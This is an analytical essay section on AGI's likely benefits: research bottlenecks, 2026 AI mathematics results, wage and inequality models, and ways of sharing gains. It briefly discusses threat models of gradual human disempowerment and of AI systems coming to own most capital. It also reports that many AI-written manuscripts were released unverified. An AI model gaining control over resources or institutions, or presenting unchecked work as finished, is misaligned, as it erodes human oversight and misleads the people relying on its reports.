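Amodei borrows from economics to ask about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. He wants this question to replace two extreme views, that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and that data and social obstacles already hold progress back so much that more intelligence would add little. A laboratory waiting for its mice to age gains little from a cleverer scientist, just as an air force that has run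 out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

Amodei thinks the other factors would at first severely limit what an AI's intelligence could achieve, but that the AI would gradually find ways around many of them. For example, it could invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals.

He applies the idea in most detail to biology, where he once worked. His "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could direct laboratory robots and human assistants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

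1. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. The supply of talent limits how often they happen. The same few people make them repeatedly, and often could have made them earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years or so to turn it into a gene-editing tool.
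3. Many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some will fail. His predictions, which he calls guesses, include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a reduction in cancer of 95 percent or more, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

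The second step is the most doubtful. Successful discoveries seem easier in hindsight than they were, since nobody keeps a list of the equally promising bacterial oddities that led nowhere. Seeing what CRISPR could do may have taken talent, but it may also have taken many researchers and a lot of luck. If it was mostly luck, more researchers would still help, but each would help less than Amodei expects.

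Testing a treatment takes longer than designing one. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until that December. Designing it instantly would have saved at most two days. Amodei could fairly reply that the technology behind the vaccine took decades to develop, and that a country of geniuses might have had it ready much sooner.

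He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If a weak drug needs 1,000 patients, one with twice the effect needs about 250, and one with ten times the effect needs about 10. But detecting rare side effects takes many patients however well the drug works. Researchers need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

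Some of Amodei's forecasts go beyond a compressed century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than speed up the existing trend. His forecast of a 150-year lifespan relies on a weaker comparison. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but, as he acknowledges, mostly because fewer children died. Slowing ageing is a different problem, and confirming directly that a treatment lets people live to 150 would take many decades. He therefore hopes for biological markers that would show much sooner whether ageing had slowed.

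Even if AI only tripled the pace of medical research, 30 years of progress would arrive in 10, and many people now dying of incurable diseases would live.

### Merging with machines, and a gentle singularity

In Amodei's account, AI works for people who remain biologically human, at least at first. He considers uploading a mind into a computer possible in principle but unlikely within the 5 to 10 years he discusses. Kurzweil wants people to escape their limits by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). He kept both dates in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which describes tiny devices in the brain that connect it to external computers.

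Merging a person with an AI would improve memory and breadth of knowledge more than speed. If the biological brain still had to do a tenth of the work of each decision at its present pace, the merged person could decide at most ten times as fast, however fast the rest became. Going beyond that would mean replacing the part that made the decision the person's own.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) uses Kurzweil's vocabulary but describes a change that feels slower. He writes that "the takeoff has started", though people still die of disease and robots do not yet walk the streets. TechRadar quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that the merge happens slowly. He expects each advance to seem ordinary soon after it arrives.

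Altman nearly states premise 8. He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else. He adds a condition in parentheses, good governance, which covers much of what the premise leaves out. He also raises the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. Doing it in a year would match the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts for biology, but a month would require a 120-fold speed-up, well beyond what Amodei thinks experiments would allow.

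Amodei later used the same definition of powerful AI to discuss its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune reported that by July 2026 Altman was looking beyond superintelligence, and he said it was the first time in over a decade that he had thought about "what is the next thing". In his 2025 essay, he had predicted that AI would probably reach new insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. AI's mathematical results in 2026 bear out the first prediction.

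### How bottlenecks limit the gain

The remaining limits cap how much AI can speed up work. If a job takes ten hours and AI eliminates nine of them, the job still takes one hour, so people can do it at most ten times as often.

Economists use a similar formula for a whole economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output rises by a factor of 1/(*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of spending on tasks AI can do and *A* is the factor by which AI raises output in those tasks. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when the price of a task falls 1 percent relative to the others, people use only half a percent more of it relative to the others. This is the formula behind the earlier table on research compute, with ρ set to −1.

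| Share of tasks AI can do | AI makes them 10 times as productive | 1,000 times | Infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

When *A* is infinite, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − *s*), so the tasks AI cannot do limit output. Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten, as much as automating the first 90 percent did. At 100 percent, no remaining tasks limit output, and it can grow as fast as the machines improve.

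AGI as defined here could not do 100 percent of tasks by itself, because it does only cognitive work and people would still have to lay pipes and lift patients. If cognitive tasks account for half of all spending, a perfect AGI without robots would double output in this calculation. With robots that could do all the physical work, including building more robots, this limit would disappear. Land, energy and raw materials could still run short, but the formula doesn't account for that because it counts only tasks.

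The numbers depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people who lose their old tasks do not help with the remaining ones. If all of them could move, the limit would rise to 1/(1 − *s*)², which is fourfold at 50 percent and a hundredfold at 90 percent. Moving people would help if the bottleneck were a shortage of nurses, but not if it were a five-year clinical trial. The second assumption is the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of AGI. If it were 0.8, automating half of all tasks could raise output 16-fold even if nobody moved, and at 1 or above there would be no limit.

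The economist Charles Jones calls this kind of problem one of weak links, because a chain breaks at its weakest link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones argue that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may limit growth, however well the others go. For example, farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now, and food has become so cheap that further improvements in growing it add little to the economy. If AI made software or legal advice similarly cheap, people would spend a larger share of their income on whatever remained scarce.

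### Explosive growth or slow adoption

Other researchers think AI could automate the last tasks quickly enough for growth to explode. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe the same loop as Davidson, in which output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output. In their account, those workers' new ideas would raise output further. They find it plausible that growth will become about ten times as fast as today's, but they think high confidence would be premature, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks could prevent it.

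Narayanan and Kapoor expect a far slower process, taking decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use them. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention does little to speed up the last one if organisations have to change first. They expect adoption to be especially slow in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms.

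The two sides disagree about how many tasks AI will eventually do, but how long that takes matters just as much. The next table shows how much the largest gains in the bottleneck calculation would add to annual growth if they were spread over different periods.

| Tasks automated | Total gain | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 15 percent a year | 3.5 percent | 1.4 percent |
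| 90 percent | 10 times | 58 percent | 12 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 151 percent | 26 percent | 9.6 percent |

A limited gain in output can look like explosive growth if it arrives within a few years, while a much larger gain spread over half a century may look like an unusually good period of ordinary growth. The bet that American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in some year by 2033 could succeed without full automation, but only if companies adopt AI at unprecedented speed.

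Judging by past technologies, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about hospitals, governments and most large companies. Their case is weaker for work that needs only computers, because an AI company can do that work itself without persuading anyone to adopt its system. Mathematics is the clearest example.

### The mathematics of 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard math problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch fixed or replaced many faulty problems between them, but those faults cannot explain such a large jump.

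Those problems had known answers, but in October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that it described as open. An unreleased model wrote them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, and the manuscripts it published cover roughly one in eleven of the problems it gave the model.

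Checking the manuscripts was much harder than producing them. A mathematician who needed two weeks for each would take about 28 years to read all 722. At three hours per manuscript, a single copy of the model could write them in 90 days. OpenAI withdrew three preprints the day after the release (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and damaged two others that relied on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 papers are about 2 percent of the total, but they include only the problems found right away. A company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

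Some manuscripts were also hard to understand. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague tried to read one about a problem he knew well, and would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him (summarised in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, 2026).

Mathematicians can avoid much of this bottleneck by having a computer check the proof. In the programming language Lean, an author writes out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel follows fixed rules and contains no AI model, so the check doesn't depend on one AI judging another. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in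 the others.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most important result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, strictly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. It states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress only on a related question. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, and that same month *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) set out to strengthen that result. Within weeks, the proof of the full hypothesis made both efforts largely unnecessary.

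Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that proof on 20 November. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude since 6 October and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of formal mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They used several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general hypothesis, which the two groups' joint statement does not mention.

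The proof is almost certainly correct, but people were still working out why it succeeds. One team reduced it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of its central logic, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes as the first accessible version. Two days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that it would be arduous for humans to understand the proof rigorously. The institute offers $1 million for a solution and had not decided whether to award it.

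Alpöge describes a collaboration to which both he and Claude contributed. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude toward the right version of it. Claude then began to outpace him, partly in an area of mathematics that he says he has not mastered. At one point it proposed repeating a construction called a theta lift about √*X* times for a sum of length *X*, or 1,000 times for a sum of a million terms. Few people would have had both the knowledge and the patience to pursue that.

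This is strong evidence that AI can exceed human limits of speed and breadth, but weaker evidence that it can do without people, because a very able mathematician chose the approach. Judging how much the AI and the mathematician each contributed also means relying on an Anthropic employee's account, published in the week the company's shares began trading, since Lean can confirm the proof but not who did what. Credit was openly disputed after OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to 24tv.ua, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denied.

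In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, went further after Alpöge's announcement, warning that AI could soon become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, Common Dreams reports. Success in mathematics does not support so broad a conclusion, because few other fields combine its advantages. Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or raw materials, and software can check a finished proof in a day.

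### Results outside mathematics

The evidence from other sciences in 2026 was much less clear. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude may still have been useful, but the discovery is poor evidence that AI could act as Amodei's virtual biologist, which would choose experiments and make discoveries without such help.

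AI research should be one of the easier tests for AI agents, because most of its experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A repeat of one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

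Two cases are too few to show what AI can do in general, and both models were older than the ones behind the autumn's mathematics. But the cases are consistent with the bottleneck calculation, because the agents could write all the code and the research still wasn't good enough. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is either correct or incorrect, and everyone already agreed that the question was worth answering. In most research, somebody also has to decide which question to ask and whether the answer means anything, and Lean can't check those judgments.

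## Whether the gains would reach people who own no AI

Premise 9 of the benefit claim is that the gains reach people generally, including people who own no AI. Those people can gain as customers if prices fall, and as workers if pay rises. Otherwise they depend on an owner or a government to give them a share.

### Who gains when AI is cheap

In the earlier pricing example, a monopolist keeps nearly all the value of its model. If it faces an equally good rival, users are far better off and the company loses money. This is why the claim that AGI would make its owner rich and powerful is in tension with the claim that it would surely benefit humanity. A monopolist could still share its profits, but people would depend on its goodwill or on a government strong enough to tax it.

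Cheap AI also hurts some people, because many of its customers compete with it for work. If a shop can rent an AI bookkeeper for $500 a year, a human bookkeeper who does the same job can't charge much more. If a monopolist charged $10,000 for the AI, the human could charge more too. Competition between AI companies therefore helps the shop by lowering the price, but it could leave the bookkeeper unable to earn a living.

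The money may also go to the owners of chips, electricity or land instead of the AI company or its users. If these resources are scarce, their owners can raise prices as AI makes them more useful. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it, though that may take a long time. Land may stay scarce because nobody can build more of it. Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year on housing and energy and $30,000 on everything else. If AGI doubles the price of housing and energy but halves the price of everything else, the household would need $55,000 to buy what it used to buy for $50,000.

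Other problems would probably come before such a large rise in rents. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, with few signs of an increase. They expect that share to approach 100 percent only once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

### Wages when machines can do every job

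Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for wages:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Steadily, without ever reaching every task | They rise forever, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
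| Early burst | Machines take over many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

The 5 and 20 years in the scenarios come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. In the AGI scenarios, output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse.

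Their basic model can show why. Suppose that a worker or a machine, on its own, can produce $20,000 a year, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the earlier bottleneck calculation. The results are:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 100 percent |
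| Half | 3 | $60,000 | $45,000 | 75 percent |
| All | 3 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 25 percent |
| All | 999 | $20 million | $20,000 | 0.1 percent |

Workers are scarce while machines can do only half the tasks. Once machines can do all of them, output rises by a third, but the wage falls to what a machine earns its owner. Building more machines after that raises output but not wages.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a similar result with a different argument. He assumes an economy with AGI and ever more compute. A person who does a job saves the compute that would otherwise do it, so competition sets that person's pay at the value of the compute saved. Pay stays above zero because compute always has other uses.

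Pay could even be higher than before AGI. In Restrepo's model, people move to whichever of the tasks they can do takes a machine the most compute. If replacing a worker took four of the machines in the example, the worker would earn $80,000, up from $45,000 when half the tasks needed people. With 996 machines per worker, labour's share of income would still be only 0.4 percent. If faster science doubled what every person and machine could produce, wages would double too, but labour's share would stay the same.

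Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, work as people used to, and produce more than they were being paid. But "before" here means an economy with no compute at all, which is the first row of the table in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fall from $45,000 to $20,000 for people whose jobs already benefit from machines.

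The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy. Korinek and Suh find that a scarce resource of this kind could eventually stop growth and make wages collapse.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, companies automate a task only when they can spare the chips, so workers have time to change jobs and total wages keep rising. If the limit is know-how, a new algorithm can automate a whole occupation as soon as it works, and pay in that occupation may drop at once. The chip shortage of 2026 looked more like the first case.

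Restrepo's figures suggest that labour's share could take a while to disappear. He puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers, so computing capacity would have to double about 16 times to catch up. But if an AGI could do a typical job with far less computation than a brain, machines would overtake people much sooner.

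Some jobs might survive because customers want a human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. Restrepo also expects hospitality and live performance to stay human, but he thinks the cost of having a machine do the same work would still limit the pay. The difference is whether people would insist on a human at any price, as many might for a judge but probably fewer would for a waiter.

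Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably while reducing output by a growing share. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises their scenarios, stresses that policy must be able to adapt because nobody knows which path the economy is on.

### Who would own the machines

If labour's share of income falls toward zero, people's incomes will depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would then grow without limit unless governments stopped it. They borrow the argument from the economist Thomas Piketty, who holds that the rich get steadily richer because they save more and earn higher returns than other people.

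Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines used to need workers. When the rich built more machines, wages rose and the return on each machine fell, which limited how far capital could pull ahead of labour. Once machines no longer need workers, nothing in the market corrects the gap between them.

Capital is already distributed much less equally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

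In practice, people own different mixes of assets. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. About half of the poorest half's wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to robot production.

Fast growth would magnify the effect of differences in saving on wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 percent. After 20 years, the first is about one and a half times as rich as the second if both earn 5 percent a year, and seven times as rich if both earn 30 percent. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent after full automation.

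Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment made their abundant labour more productive. If labour stops being valuable, a country with little capital has no comparable way to catch up. A bookkeeper in Nairobi might lose work to an American AI model and have no claim on benefits funded by American taxes.

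In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht responds to their claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. He also complains that the essay treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

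Once machines can do every task, a tax on capital would not lower wages by slowing investment. Economists often object that such a tax hurts workers, because people invest less and workers have fewer machines to use. But in the last two rows of the wage table, the wage is the same with 3 machines per worker as with 999. Someone living on wages alone would lose nothing if the tax slowed investment, though someone living on the tax revenue would.

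Trammell and Patel's conclusion is also mostly about relative incomes. They accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms. A person who earns $80,000 while the average income is $20 million is better off than someone who earns $45,000 today, as long as the rich don't bid up the price of everything scarce. Such a gain would be enough for premise 9, which doesn't require equality.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper discussed below, raises a more pessimistic objection in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He doubts that the heirs of today's rich would end up owning everything, because AI systems would understand the new forms of capital better than any human investor and could end up owning nearly all of it. AI systems could hold property for themselves only if the law allowed it or wasn't enforced. Still, people who put their savings in an index fund today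 might find that it no longer covers the economy's most valuable assets.

### What the labour market showed by mid-2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already hurting some workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

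From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. News reports can easily make this gap sound like a 19 percent fall in jobs, when the actual fall was about 11 percent.

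The pattern is consistent with AI being a cause. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the drop is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Companies are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. However, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

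Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say their figures are descriptive and do not prove that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work. The New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home. But the gap in the ADP data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

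Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of official US unemployment figures, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group normally rises in June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

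Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. When Fairlie and Wu also counted as unemployed the graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase that summer. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely, which gives Deming's explanation some support.

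The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café does not appear among programmers in the payroll data but counts as employed in the survey. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. Together, the studies suggest that AI may have affected which jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

Neither study can show what AGI would do. In Korinek and Suh's model, with a fixed stock of capital, automation first raises wages and later lowers them, so wages could be healthy in 2026 and still collapse later. Weak junior hiring would not prove that a collapse is coming either, because an economy can reorganise entry-level work and still need people. The table's largest drop in wages comes when machines take over the last tasks, and AI in mid-2026 was nowhere near doing that.

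### Ways of sharing the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. Signing costs a company little, since it will probably never earn that much, but the high threshold also limits the promise's value. Suppose the clause applied to profits above 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year. An owner who kept Nordhaus's 2.2 percent of the gains, or $220 billion a year in the earlier example, would owe nothing.

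The clause therefore matters only if the ownership claim is largely true, and in that case someone would have to enforce the clause against one of the most powerful companies in history. OpenAI has abandoned a similar promise. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. In its 2025 restructuring, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit a 26 percent stake instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but if the company ever makes windfall profits, it would be worth less than a claim on everything above a cap.

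A public wealth fund avoids this problem by owning assets from the start. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A fund that owned only a small stake in one AI company would pay much less. The 5 percent of OpenAI that the American government might receive would be worth only about $200 for each American. A fund would also have to own chipmakers, power companies and land, because nobody knows which of them will end up with the profits. And if investors already expect AGI, the prices the fund pays will reflect that.

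Governments can tax profits wherever they arise. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances, because people care less about the money they leave behind than about the money they will spend themselves. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, since growth would then depend directly on how much people reinvested.

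Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, the first of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the second, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after roughly a decade at a 5 percent return, or after no more than a year at a 100 percent return. Factories that need no workers can be built almost anywhere. A tax on land avoids this problem, but it can't raise more than landowners earn from the land.

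They also describe a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, that in the simplest case would discourage neither saving nor investment. It would give people an income but still leave nearly all the capital with a few owners. Someone who worries about poverty might accept that, but it wouldn't resolve concerns about the owners' power.

Cash payments are the simplest way to spend the revenue. In an American trial that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. That reduction matters when the economy needs their work, but it would hardly matter if machines could do the work instead. Paying $1,000 a month to every American would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 13 percent of current output. If AGI tripled output,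 the same payments would cost a little over 4 percent.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose earnings everyone shares. Owning a share of the compute is probably safer than relying on a cash payment, because a legislature can cut the payment in any budget, whereas courts usually protect property. But neither would help a bookkeeper in Nairobi much unless the countries that own the machines agree to pay foreigners, a hope that Trammell and Patel call utopian.

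### Whether anyone would have to share

All these schemes need the consent of people in power, who may stop needing anyone else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AGI to oil in countries where the government lives on oil revenue. Such a government has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on their work or taxes. AGI could put governments and companies everywhere in the same position.

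The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that countries that depend on oil tend to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

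The Gulf monarchies may be the closest comparison. Their rulers share oil money generously with citizens, whose labour they hardly need, but give them little say in government. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreign workers, who are not entitled to those benefits. Rulers can evidently share wealth with people whose work they don't need, but they also decide who receives it.

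*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from the economy to the state and culture. It argues that these systems have served people partly because they could not run without people. If companies replace their staff with AI, ministries their officials and armies their soldiers, each for sensible reasons, ordinary people could lose most of their influence without anyone planning a coup.

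Trammell and Patel reject the claim that democracy needs workers. They accept that industrial workers may have won the vote because the economy depended on them, but argue that people can also have power if they can cause enough destruction. If AI lets many people make biological weapons, for example, governments might have to take their demands seriously. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that such weapons threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and would give the state a reason to control its population more tightly. This reply is convincing, because a government that feared its citizens in this way would be more likely to watch them than to give them money.

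Public pensions are a better argument for Trammell and Patel's side. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend about 8 percent of national output on their pensions, because pensioners vote and governments generally obey the law. But workers also support pensions, since they expect to retire, and a government that ignored an election would need soldiers and police to carry out its orders. AGI could weaken both protections. Elections and courts might survive for a long time without these protections, but no country has tested this.

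In 2026 governments and companies still depended on people's work, so voters and employees could still win shares, taxes or legal rights that would be harder to obtain later. A government could later take such rights away, but it would have to do so openly.

Foreign aid gives some idea of how generous people are toward others who have no vote and no power over them. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income. In the last row of the wage table, that share of output would be about $66,000 per worker, more than three times the wage. With only three machines per worker, it would be about $270. A very small share would be enough in an extremely rich economy, but people who had just lost their jobs would need help long before the economy got that rich.

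## Whether progress toward AGI would surely benefit humanity

A fair system for sharing the gains from AGI would be worth little if AGI ended in disaster. Premise 10 of the benefit claim, that the good outcome is certain, rules out disaster. But most arguments for this premise support a weaker claim, either that AGI could benefit humanity or that it probably would and is worth some risk.

One plausible way for AGI to lead to a cure for cancer is enough to show that AGI could benefit humanity. Showing that it is worth the risk requires estimating how likely it is to go wrong and how bad that would be. Showing that it would surely benefit humanity requires ruling out everything that could go wrong, including a war between states racing to build AGI, a seizure of power by the people who control it, and a system that nobody controls.

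### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose AGI leads either to success or to a catastrophe *k* times as bad as success is good. If success is worth 1 and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − *p*) − *kp*. Never building AGI counts as 0, so going ahead is better only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*):

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good success is | Going ahead is better in expectation if the risk is below |
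| --- | --- |
| 1/34 as bad | 97.1 percent |
| Equally bad | 50 percent |
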